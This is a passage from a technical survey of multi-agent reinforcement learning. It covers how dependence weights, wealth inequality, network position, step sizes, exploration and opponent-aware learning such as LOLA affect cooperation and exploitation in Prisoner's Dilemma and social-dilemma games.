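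Suppose agents A and B can each give up 1 point to help the other. A's help is worth 4 points to B, but B's help is worth only 2 to A. In interdependence theory, A has more control over B's results than B has over A's, and the dependence formula gives 0.94 for B and 0.80 for A. If they meet only once, selfish agents will both refuse to help, however unequal their dependence.

If the agents meet repeatedly and each stops helping for good once the other refuses, B, the more dependent agent, has more reason to keep helping than A. B earns 3 points a round from mutual help, or 4 points once by refusing, so it does better by helping if its discount factor is above 1/4. A earns 1 point a round, or 2 points once, so its discount factor must be above 1/2. If both have a discount factor of 0.4, only B has reason to keep helping. A can exploit B only once, however, because B then stops helping.

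B would lose this protection if it also cared about A. If B gave A's reward more than half the weight of its own, it would keep giving up 1 point to give A 2, whatever A did. Dependence alone gives B a reason to help A only when helping keeps A cooperating.

### Turning dependence into concern

Dependence and concern become the same number in a set of 20 simulated games that Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, based on business relationships in which firms both cooperate and compete. Each game has a matrix of weights between 0 and 1. The weight Dᵢⱼ sets how much agent j's game reward counts for agent i:

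effective reward of i = own reward + Σ Dᵢⱼ × reward of j

where the sum runs over the other agents. To set a weight for real firms, Pant and Yu score how far one relies on the other for things such as supplies, patents and governance, then take a weighted average of the scores. One of their cases is the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels from 2004 to 2011. Sony relied more on Samsung's factories than Samsung relied on Sony, so Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64.

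Pant and Yu argue that these weights describe the structure of a relationship, not goodwill. A firm does lose money when its only supplier fails, but if the game's payoffs are complete, the firm's own reward already includes that loss. Adding a share of the supplier's reward makes the firm's agent learn as if it cared about the supplier. In a two-player game, the formula is the cosine version of SVO on a different scale, with angles of about 40.7° for Sony and 32.6° for Samsung.

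The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, shows what this can do to the more dependent side:

| Weight on partner | CC | CD | DC | DD | Reply to C | Reply to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 5.58 | 4.30 | 5 | 1.86 | C | C |
| 0.64 | 4.92 | 3.20 | 5 | 1.64 | D | C |

The agent with a dependence of 0.86 always cooperates. The agent at 0.64 still gains by defecting on a cooperator, because it gets 5 instead of the 4.92 it would get by cooperating. In the only equilibrium, the more dependent agent therefore earns a game reward of 0 and the less dependent one earns 5.

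Under Pant and Yu's general condition, an agent is better off harming its partner when its own gain exceeds the partner's loss multiplied by the weight. In this game, that puts the threshold at a weight of 2/3. The less dependent agent's weight is just below this, and at 0.67 that agent would cooperate too.

This illustration is not a finding about Samsung or Sony, whose business did not have these payoffs. In Pant and Yu's own version of the joint venture, agents choose their level of cooperation on a continuous scale, and trust between them falls faster than it builds.

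### What happened when the weights were switched on

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on their games with three kinds of reward: each agent's own payoff, the weighted sum above, and the average of everyone's payoffs. To measure the effect of the weights, they subtracted the return without weights from the return with them, then divided by the return with weights. The table gives the median result for each type of game, over 287 combinations of algorithm and game.

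| Type of game | Median share of return due to the weights |
|---|---|
| Collective action | 59.7% |
| Fixed interdependence | 30.9% |
| Reciprocity | 29.2% |
| Trust | 24.2% |

The median also varied by algorithm. It was below 20% for four algorithms, three based on PPO and one on a related actor-critic method, and between 34% and 53% for most of the others. In five combinations, all in trust games, returns were lower with the weights than without them.

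These shares are hard to interpret because the returns with weights seem to include the weighted payoffs of the other agents. If so, they would rise even if nobody changed its behaviour. Suppose n agents earn the same amount and each gives every other agent a weight of D. The share due to the weights is then

(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D)

With four agents and D = 0.5, the share is 60%, close to the median for collective action games, which have four to six agents. With D = 1, it is 1 − 1/n, which roughly matches the growth with the number of agents that Pant and Yu report for those games. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the way the returns were counted. If so, the four algorithms with low shares may have earned less from the game itself, whereas Pant and Yu take the low shares as a sign that these algorithms ignored the weights.

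The weights also affected which algorithms did best. In a game based on Apple's App Store, when agents learned from their own payoffs, the best independent learner was 8.1% ahead of the best method with centralized training, in which agents learn from one another's observations but act on their own. With the weights on, the best independent learner was 1.7% behind. The leading type of method changed in 11 of the 20 games.

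In a game based on the Apache open-source project, three algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 runs with the weights, but in only 4 of 39 without them. The weights were probably not the root cause, because the same algorithms failed in all 135 runs of a shorter follow-up, whichever reward they learned from.

Pant and Yu compared only full weights with no weights, so none of this shows what happens as dependence rises. They also did not report separate results for the more dependent and less dependent agents. An experiment that raised one agent's weight in steps while holding the other's fixed would answer both questions.

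The researchers checked for exploitation with scripted agents. All the agents cooperated at half their maximum until one of them abruptly stopped. In 504 tests, that agent never gained at the others' expense. Reducing cooperation gradually near the end of an episode worked in 6 of the 20 games, but raised the agent's return by at most 0.41%. Trained agents might find better ways to exploit a partner. The tests also always used the same agent as the defector, so in a game with unequal weights they covered only one side of the relationship.

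### Rich and poor agents facing the same disaster

To see the effect of an unequal situation alone, we need agents with the same preferences. In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (2022), Merhej, Santos and colleagues trained 200 independent learners to play in random groups, usually of six. Each agent contributes either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If the contributions reach a target, the group avoids a disaster. Otherwise, the disaster strikes with probability r and takes 70% of each agent's remaining wealth. The target equals the contributions of three agents with average wealth.

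In the equal population, every agent starts with 1 unit of wealth. In the unequal population, a fifth of the agents are rich and start with 2.5 units, while the rest are poor and start with 0.625. Every agent learns from the change in the logarithm of its own wealth, so a rich agent and a poor one lose the same effective reward when they each give up a tenth of their wealth.

However, a rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target, while a poor agent's covers about 21%. In a group with one rich agent and five poor ones, the rich agent and any one poor agent can reach the target together, but without the rich agent, all five poor agents must contribute. The poor agents therefore depend on the rich agent much more than it depends on any one of them.

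Rich agents learned to contribute more often than agents in the equal population, and poor agents less often. The two populations collected about the same total, but the unequal one missed the target more often at every level of risk, sometimes twice as often. This was mainly because about a quarter of its groups had no rich member. These groups needed five of their six agents to contribute, and 95.5% of them failed at r = 0.3. Poor agents lost a larger share of their wealth than rich ones, and the gap widened as the disaster became more likely.

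The less dependent agents gave more, the reverse of what happened in the weighted Prisoner's Dilemma. They did so because their contributions were more likely to decide whether the group succeeded, not because they cared more about the others. Poor agents could benefit from this only when they shared a group with a rich agent.

For that reason, inequality did less harm in larger groups, and eventually it helped. With r = 0.3, the share of groups that reached the target in the equal population fell from 85% in pairs, the best result of any arrangement, to about 40% in groups of 20, because larger groups found it harder to coordinate. In the unequal population it stayed near 50%. Groups with only poor members succeeded 30% of the time in pairs and 2% in groups of ten, but they also became much rarer as group size grew.

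Merhej and colleagues also gave agents different perceptions of risk. They trained half the agents with a disaster probability of r − δ and half with r + δ, then evaluated all of them at the true risk, r. The agents had therefore learned to expect different risks, although their actual exposure was the same. In the earlier public goods game, agents differed in their attitudes to risk instead. The researchers leave unequal losses from the disaster to future work.

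A small difference in perception (δ = 0.1) mattered only when the true risk was also small. At r = 0.1, agents that overestimated the risk contributed about 45% of the time, and those that underestimated it about 3%. Both types benefited almost equally from the group's success, so the agents that underestimated the risk kept more of their wealth. At r = 0.5, larger differences in perception reduced contributions and left both types worse off by similar amounts. Their outcomes differed only when agents mostly met others of their own type, because those that underestimated the risk were then in groups that usually failed.

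These results come from one learning rule and five runs per setting. Merhej and colleagues note that in earlier models where agents copy successful peers, wealth inequality can increase cooperation if the rich and the poor copy one another.

### Caring about the centre of a network

Differences in wealth make agents' situations unequal but don't change their preferences. Gao and Ventresca's networked agents instead have equal access to the apples but differ in whose rewards they count. Besides the rule that an agent counts the rewards of all its neighbours, they tested two others on networks of 5 to 20 agents. Under one, an agent counts only the rewards of neighbours that form a triangle with it. Under the other, it counts only the rewards of neighbours on a shortest path to the most central agent.

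The star network gives the clearest comparison. The outer agents count the same rewards under the rule based on the most central agent as when they count all their neighbours' rewards. The two conditions differ only in whether the hub counts the outer agents' rewards or just its own.

That one change reversed the hub's results in Cleanup. The hub that cared about everyone spent its time cleaning the river in all five runs and got almost no apples, whereas the hub that cared only about itself did almost no cleaning and collected more apples than any other agent. The outer agents' concern for the hub did not protect it when it cared about them in return.

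The triangle rule produced a similar split between groups. In a five-agent network shaped like a house, the three agents in the roof cared about each other and the two at the base cared only about themselves. At least one roof agent became a full-time cleaner in every run, while others in the roof could specialise in eating. The two base agents never cleaned and gathered more apples than the roof agents.

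In Harvest, the best-connected agents in most of the five-agent networks earned the least but ended up firing the fining beam more than most others. Gao and Ventresca interpret the firing as protecting their neighbours' apples from agents that overeat. That would explain why they accept the loss, but the measure of aggressiveness only counts how often an agent fires, not whom it hits. In the star network, the hub learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fined each other indiscriminately, and the group collected less than in any other network.

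An agent with more connections also gives more total weight to others' rewards, because the formula adds up its neighbours' rewards instead of averaging them. In a five-agent star, the hub gives others four times as much weight as an outer agent does. Averaging would help separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of this extra weight.

### How coupling limits separate learning

Strong ties between agents can also make independent learning harder, even when the agents have no conflict. *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise with a measure called the dependence level.

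They start with a system in which every agent has its own local state, such as the charge in its battery. The system is separable if each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. The dependence level, ℰ, is the distance between the real system and the separable model that fits it best:

ℰ = min over separable models of (max over states and joint actions of the distance between the real and modelled probabilities of the next state)

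The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same event. For example, suppose agent 1's machine works tomorrow with probability 0.8 if agent 2 maintains it and 0.2 if not, and the agents don't otherwise affect each other. A separable model must ignore agent 2's action, so its best prediction is 0.5. That is off by 0.3 whether or not agent 2 maintains the machine, so ℰ = 0.3.

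The level would be the same if agent 2 depended on agent 1 instead, so ℰ measures how strongly a system is coupled but not who depends on whom.

Jin and colleagues proved that two kinds of independent learner, one using Q-learning and the other an actor-critic method, approach the best joint policy to within an error proportional to ℰ. More data does not reduce this part of the error bound, and halving the rest takes about four times as much data. The bound covers the worst case, so agents in a tightly coupled system may still do better.

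One remedy is to let some of the agents learn together. In a three-agent example, Jin and colleagues let two agents share information and act as one. The dependence level is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875 depending on which two they pair, so the choice of pair can matter a lot if only a few agents can coordinate.

The guarantee applies to cooperative problems, where the aim is to maximise the agents' total reward, so a low dependence level does not rule out exploitation. The game where A and B can help each other has no changing states, and ℰ is zero. Jin and colleagues define a similar level for rewards, which measures how far the total reward is from a sum of separate contributions. This level is also zero, because A's help always adds 3 points to the total and B's always adds 1. Both agents could learn to help while ignoring each other if each learned from its own contribution to the total, but they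 learn to refuse if each learns from its own payoff in a single round.

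## How much of the outcome is due to the learning rule?

Selfish learners with no memory of earlier rounds sometimes cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for long stretches, even though selfish agents have no reason to help each other in a single round. They have no preference for helping, and without memory they can't threaten to punish defection, so the explanation must lie in how they turn rewards into behaviour. That depends on how much they adjust their estimates after each round, how often they act at random, what they remember and how much weight they give to later rewards.

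### Learning values and learning a policy

When an action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, a Q-learner corrects its estimate for that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α is also called the step size, and all the other estimates stay as they were. In a share ε of rounds, the exploration rate, the agent picks an action at random.

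Policy gradient changes the probabilities of the actions directly. Suppose a memoryless agent cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a higher θ means more cooperation. In the simplest version of the method, a round with reward r changes θ by

- α × r × (1 − p) if the agent cooperated
- −α × r × p if it defected

On average, θ therefore changes by α × p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean reward for cooperating and the mean reward for defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent whose partner cooperates with probability q has a mean reward of 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting. The average change in θ is −α × p(1 − p)(1 + q), which is negative for any p and q between 0 and 1. Two such agents drift towards defection whatever their step sizes, though a lucky run of outcomes can interrupt the drift if the steps are large. If one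 agent learns more slowly, it cooperates for longer, and the faster one exploits it in the meantime.

This average is based on the partner's current behaviour for both actions. A Q-learner may instead compare a recent estimate of one action's value with an old estimate of the other's, made when its partner behaved differently.

### One trial defection

Suppose two selfish, memoryless Q-learners play the same game with a discount factor of 0, so each learns only from the current round. Both have estimates of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so both cooperate. Then agent A defects once at random. The table shows what happens next if A has a step size of 0.4 and neither agent makes another random move.

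| B's step size | Round | A's move | B's move | A's new estimates (C, D) | B's new estimates (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | D | C | 3, 3.2 | 1.8, 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | D | D | 3, 2.32 | 1.8, 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | C | C | 3, 2.32 | 2.28, 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | D | C | 3, 3.2 | 2.7, 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | D | C | 3, 3.92 | 2.43, 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | D | C | 3, 4.35 | 2.19, 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | D | C | 3, 4.61 | 1.97, 2 |
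| 0.1 | 5 | D | D | 3, 3.17 | 1.97, 1.9 |

When both step sizes are 0.4, B defects after a single bad round. Mutual defection then lowers A's estimate for defecting below 3, and both agents return to cooperation. When B's step size is 0.1, its estimate for cooperating falls so slowly that A exploits it four rounds in a row. A earns 20 points and B earns 0 in those four rounds, compared with 12 and 7 when B's step size is 0.4.

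A's advantage does not last. After round 5, the agents take turns exploiting each other and defecting together, and they do not both cooperate again until round 17. Over the first 16 rounds, A earns 34 points when paired with the slow learner and 48 when paired with the fast one. The slow learner earns 19, compared with 43 for the fast one. Both agents have the same motive in both cases, but the difference in step size turns a brief lapse into a long period of exploitation and mutual defection.

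### Cooperation without retaliation

B defects in round 2 because it follows its estimates. It has no record of A's move, so the defection isn't punishment, although it looks like it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies this kind of cooperation in a game where two agents start with 2 dollars each. They can put their money into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. An agent always earns more by keeping its money, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a higher g makes cooperation more attractive.

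In simulations with a step size of 0.05, an exploration rate of 0.1 and high starting estimates, memoryless Q-learners settled on defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short spells of defection. During cooperation, occasional random defections raise an agent's estimate for defecting until it switches. Its partner soon switches too, and mutual defection lowers both agents' estimates for defecting. The agents now rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the period when the partner was cooperating. Both agents therefore return to cooperating at about the same time.

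Banchio and Mantegazza worked out how much exploration this cycle can withstand when both agents use the same algorithm and have the same starting estimates. Cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g is 1.8, the limit is about 0.67, far above the rates of 0.1 or less that researchers normally use. Below the limit, the starting estimates determine whether the agents settle into this cycle or into defection. Above it, they always learn to defect.

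More accurate learning also removes the cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent learns to defect if it updates its estimates for both actions at the same rate, for example by working out what the other move would have earned. This result holds even if the partner uses a different algorithm. In the example where both agents have a step size of 0.4, this kind of updating would lead A to exploit B for two rounds, after which both agents would defect for good. The rates must be equal between one agent's two actions, so giving both agents the same step size does not have this effect.

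*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that, in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, memoryless learners that keep exploring at a very low rate eventually spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The model allows the two agents to have different step sizes, but the example shows that cooperation can also break down when they are equal. After the first lapse, B's estimate for defecting is only 1.6. If A tries defecting again once B's estimate for cooperating has recovered to 3, B cooperates for one round too many. A series of mismatched moves follows, and the pair ends in mutual defection even though both step sizes are 0.4.

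The two results are compatible because they describe different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the size of each correction become very small while exploration stays fixed, whereas Xu and Zhao keep the correction size fixed and let exploration become rare. Xu and Zhao also find that reaching the equilibrium can take extremely long, especially with a high discount factor. A simulation that ends in cooperation after many thousands of rounds may therefore still show a temporary state.

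### Getting out of mutual defection

Once two memoryless learners are defecting, neither can restore cooperation alone. If one tries cooperating, it earns 0, and its partner earns 5 for defecting. Both have to try cooperating in the same round, and they must then learn enough from that one success to repeat it. Suppose each agent in the example has an estimate of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If both cooperate once, each earns 3, and its estimate for cooperating rises to 3α, where α is the step size. This is more than 1 only if α is above 1/3.

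*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) found a similar dependence on step size in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents receive 2 for mutual cooperation, −0.5 for cooperating with a defector, 2.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.95, and both agents began with a slightly higher estimate for defecting than for cooperating. The table shows their chance of escaping mutual defection within 10,000 rounds.

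| Step size | Exploration 0.05 | Exploration 0.1 | Exploration 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% |

Escaping raised the agents' rewards only slightly. With a step size of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, they earned only 1.16 per round on average, because the settings that helped them start cooperating also made them stop. With a step size of 0.1, cooperation lasts a long time if the agents begin with it, but they cannot find it from a bad start. Banchio and Mantegazza's result therefore depends heavily on their high starting estimates.

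Agents can also escape mutual defection if they have good and bad luck at the same time. When Compte made the payoffs random, with a step size of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.05, both agents cooperated in 48% of rounds if their luck was shared and in 5% if it was independent. A run of shared bad luck can make both agents stop defecting at the same time, but independent luck usually makes only one of them stop.

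### Remembering the last round

Agents that remember the last round can choose whether to cooperate based on what happened in it. The Pavlov strategy, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if the two players made the same move last round and defects if they made different ones. If one of two Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that.

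*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov. The agents first learn to cooperate after mutual defection, because their starting estimate of the value of doing so is higher than what they earn by defecting. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. This gradually lowers their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation, until continuing to cooperate looks better. The proof covers learning without exploration and, if the step size is small enough, learning with a little exploration.

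The agents must also value the next round enough. A player that defects against Pavlov earns 5 now and 1 in the next round, when both defect, instead of 3 in each. With general payoffs, defecting is not worthwhile if

γ > (gain from exploiting a cooperator) / (loss from mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation)

For payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. It is only 0.125 in Banchio and Mantegazza's game when g is 1.8. It is again 1 in Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, so their selfish agents, which also remembered one round, could not have sustained cooperation with Pavlov. Their constant mutual defection may therefore be partly due to the choice of payoffs.

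In the Pavlov proof, both agents share one table of estimates, so they always change their policies together. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave each agent its own table but used identical settings for both. The agents never stopped exploring, so they could keep moving in and out of cooperation. The team measured how much time the agents spent in each pattern over 200 million rounds.

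Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will take up most of the time when

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for exploiting a cooperator and P for mutual defection. They derived this by comparing how large an error in an agent's estimates would have to be to dislodge Pavlov or constant defection. For example, if T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the required discount factor is 0.43 with almost no exploration, 0.54 with an exploration rate of 0.1 and 0.71 with a rate of 0.2.

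The rule is an approximation, but it separated cooperative from uncooperative cases well across 13,680 combinations of settings. Its accuracy scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula omits the step size because step size mainly affects how long the agents take to reach their long-run pattern. With step sizes and exploration rates near 0.01, even 200 million rounds could be too few to reach it.

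Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a grid of simulations over that lower range, with step sizes and exploration rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and the same values for both agents. Cooperative strategies began to appear when the payoffs' pull towards cooperation was strong enough relative to their pull towards defection. The required ratio was proportional to the exploration rate, multiplied by a correction for the step size that Schaefer estimated from the simulations. This ratio was similar for high and low starting estimates, so these learners depended less on a favourable start than the memoryless ones did. The Q-learners' cooperation rates correlated above 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments under similar conditions.

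### When exploration helps

More exploration reduces cooperation in most of these results, but it can help when defection damages the environment. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that can each give up 1 point to give the other 5. If either agent defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each round.

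With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation has a return of 40. An agent that defects once on a cooperative partner gets 5 immediately but loses so much while the environment recovers that its return is only about 16. If the partner always defects, however, the environment degrades anyway, and cooperating only loses the agent another point. Cooperation and defection can therefore both be stable.

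The agents in this model are actor-critic learners that get a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, which makes them explore. With a weak bonus of 0.5, they learned to cooperate from only about half of the possible starting policies. With a bonus of 1.5, they learned to cooperate from every starting policy that gave both moves some chance. The bonus kept agents from committing firmly to defection, and their occasional cooperation preserved the environment often enough to make further cooperation worthwhile. Much larger bonuses also weakened cooperation because they pushed agents towards choosing at random.

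The effect of exploration therefore depends on why the agents cooperate. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents cooperate because their estimates are out of date, and exploration corrects those estimates. In the degrading environment, cooperation earns more over time, and exploration helps agents discover this. A similar bonus can also stop behaviour from changing erratically. Geng and colleagues studied a game where one agent wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. They found that learners with a high discount factor behaved chaotically without exploration, but a bonus of 0.1 led them to a stable mixture of moves.

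### Is valuing the future a preference?

The discount factor is hard to classify as either part of the learning rule or a preference. Meylahn and Schäfer list it with the step size and exploration rate as a setting of the algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) does the same in a pricing game where two designers each choose all three settings for their own Q-learner. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it as how much an agent cares about the future, which makes it sound like a preference.

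One test of whether a setting is part of the learning rule or closer to a preference is whether it would still matter to an agent that already knew everything about the game and its partner. The step size would not matter, because the agent would have nothing left to learn. The discount factor is closer to a preference because it can still change which behaviour is best, as it did for the Mars rover choosing between a short and a long route. However, it changes how an agent adds up rewards over time, not the individual rewards.

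In this later paper, Geng and colleagues calculated how much agents must value the future for cooperation to be stable. When cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the conditions include:

- **Pavlov with the same partner:** γ > c/(b − c).
- **Reputation:** γ × q > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. Agents that defect lose their good reputation, and others then defect on them.
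- **A changing environment:** γ > c/(b₁ − b₂), where the benefit is b₁ in a good state and b₂ in a bad one. Any defection leads to the bad state, and mutual cooperation restores the good one.

When an agent gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 5, agents playing Pavlov need a discount factor above 0.25 to sustain cooperation. If they instead rely on reputations that they see 90% of the time, the threshold is about 0.22. If the benefit falls from 5 to 2 in the bad state, the threshold is 1/3.

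The same test of stability applies to Q-learning and to an actor-critic method, so under either rule the payoffs and the discount factor determine whether cooperation can last. They don't settle whether agents will start cooperating. For example, in a Stag Hunt where all agents began by defecting, those that updated their estimates from smaller batches of experience switched to cooperation sooner. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, and the noise can lead agents to stop defecting.

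For memoryless learners, the discount factor acts more like a learning setting than a preference. It does not appear in Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on exploration, and the agents in the worked example cooperated with a discount factor of 0. But Xu and Zhao found that raising it can greatly prolong cooperation. Their agents cannot reward or punish past moves, so cooperation lasts longer because the discount factor changes their estimates. An experiment that compares preferences should therefore also hold the discount factor fixed.

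### When the learners differ

The simulations of cooperation among Q-learners mostly give both agents the same settings, so they show little about who would exploit whom if the settings differed. But Compte tested unequal learners by adding a bias to the rule for choosing moves. An agent with a bias of 0.08 cooperates unless it estimates that defecting is worth over 0.08 more than cooperating.

With a step size of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, two agents with no bias toward cooperating earned 1.16 each per round. When both had a bias of 0.04, they cooperated far more and earned 1.74 each. But when an agent with a bias of 0.08 played an unbiased partner, it earned only 0.5 and the partner earned 1.89. The bias acts like a mild preference for cooperating, but it is not part of the effective reward, because the agent never learns from it. Someone who saw only the agent's moves could easily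 mistake the bias for a kinder motive.

An agent can sometimes gain by learning more slowly than the others. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), agents repeatedly choose among routes that slow down as more agents use them. The group does best if everyone has a step size of about 0.6, but an agent can then gain by lowering its own to about 0.01. The choice of learning rule is a social dilemma here, since each designer has a reason to depart from the setting that is best for everyone. Smaller differences in step size may matter less. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports similar levels of collusion among one group of pretrained Q-learners in a pricing game across step sizes from 0.4 to 0.7.

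In *Improved cooperation by balancing exploration and exploitation in intertemporal social dilemma tasks* (2021), Cheng, Liu and colleagues varied learning rates in groups of six agents playing a game like Cleanup. Each agent had a target reward, and its learning rate shrank to zero as its recent rewards approached the target. Groups that mixed low and high targets collected more in total than groups with only high or only low targets. The agents with low targets collected rubbish while the others picked apples, which also made the rewards less equal.

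This result is weak evidence that varied learning rates help. An agent with a low target stops learning once it has earned a modest amount, so the target works partly as a preference for having enough. In the mixed groups, the agents with low targets also started in the area with the rubbish. Collecting rubbish earned 5 points, compared with 10 for an apple. Cleaning earns nothing in the original game, so agents there have much more reason to leave the work to others.

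An experiment would have to vary motives and learning rules independently to separate their effects. Pant and Yu came close by training the same algorithms with and without weights on other agents' rewards. Adding the weights often changed which type of method did best. The trial-defection example shows on a small scale how motives and learning rules can interact. The table gives the round in which both agents cooperate again after A's trial defection, with A's step size at 0.4. In the second row, both agents have guilt of 0.6 and no envy, so each values exploiting a cooperator at 2 instead of 5.

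| Both agents' motive | B's step size 0.4 | B's step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | round 3 | round 17 |
| Guilt | round 4 | round 2 |

If B learns more slowly, selfish agents take 14 rounds longer to return to cooperation, but agents with guilt preferences return two rounds sooner. When A is selfish, it keeps exploiting B while B is slow to react. When A has guilt preferences, it has no incentive to repeat its defection, so cooperation resumes at once unless B has already learned to defect.

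## What happens when an agent anticipates how others learn?

In the trial-defection example, agent A exploited B for four rounds because B was slow to learn, but A had not planned this. Neither agent considered how its moves were changing what the other did. A learning-aware agent takes this into account, so it may choose a policy partly for what its partner will learn from it. This can lead two selfish agents to cooperate, but it can also let a learning-aware agent exploit a partner that learns in the ordinary way.

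### Predicting the partner's next step

The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns, which depend on both sets of parameters. An ordinary policy-gradient learner with step size δ changes its parameters in the direction that raises its own return if its partner stays the same:

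change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

But the partner is about to take a step too. A LOLA agent predicts that step as η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the look-ahead step, and tries to raise the return it will get afterwards. For small steps, this adds a second term:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains from a change in its partner's policy. The last factor measures how much the agent can alter its partner's learning by changing its own policy.

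To see why this favours tit-for-tat, suppose each agent can give up 1 point to give the other 5. The LOLA agent cooperates with probability x if its partner cooperated in the last round and with probability y if its partner defected. The partner cooperates with the same probability in every round. When the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point now and gains 5γ(x − y) on average in the next round, so it learns to cooperate if 5γ(x − y) is above 1. The LOLA agent benefits when its partner learns to cooperate, so the added term raises x and lowers y. At x = 1 and y = 0, the agent is playing tit-for-tat.

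The ordinary term lowers both x and y, because the agent loses a point whenever it cooperates. If the agent adjusts x directly and learns from its average reward per round, the added term outweighs the ordinary one whenever η is above 0.05.

Agents need memory for this anticipation to lead to cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a memoryless agent that cooperates with probability p gives its partner a gain of 1 + p from defecting. If the agent cooperated more, the partner would learn to defect faster, so the term that accounts for the partner's learning also pushes the agent towards defection.

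Foerster and colleagues tested agents that remembered the last round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| Pair | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

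Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner earned less than its partner but more than it would have earned with another ordinary learner. An agent did better by using LOLA, whichever method its partner used. Agents that anticipated a partner using LOLA did no better than agents that used LOLA itself.

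These agents knew their partner's exact parameters and rewards. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents that didn't know their partner's parameters, using a grid game called the Coin Game. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from past moves. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

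### How far to look ahead

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) varied the look-ahead step in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents have no past moves to respond to, but each can predict how the other would act against it. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, each agent must choose without predicting at least 0.1% of the time. An agent learns how often to predict, how to act without a prediction, and how to respond to each predicted move. It can therefore learn a counterpart of tit-for-tat that cooperates if it predicts cooperation.

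The payoffs were 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection. If only one agent defected, it got 40 and the other got 0. Both agents took real steps of size 1, while their look-ahead steps ranged from 0.1 to 100. Hutter ran each setting 100 times, for 1,000 learning steps per run. With the smallest look-ahead, the agents almost always defected, as ordinary learners do. With a look-ahead of about 3, mutual cooperation was almost certain. With larger look-aheads, cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome. The average score fell from 29.8 points when both agents had a look-ahead of 3 to 23.9 when both had a look-ahead of 30.

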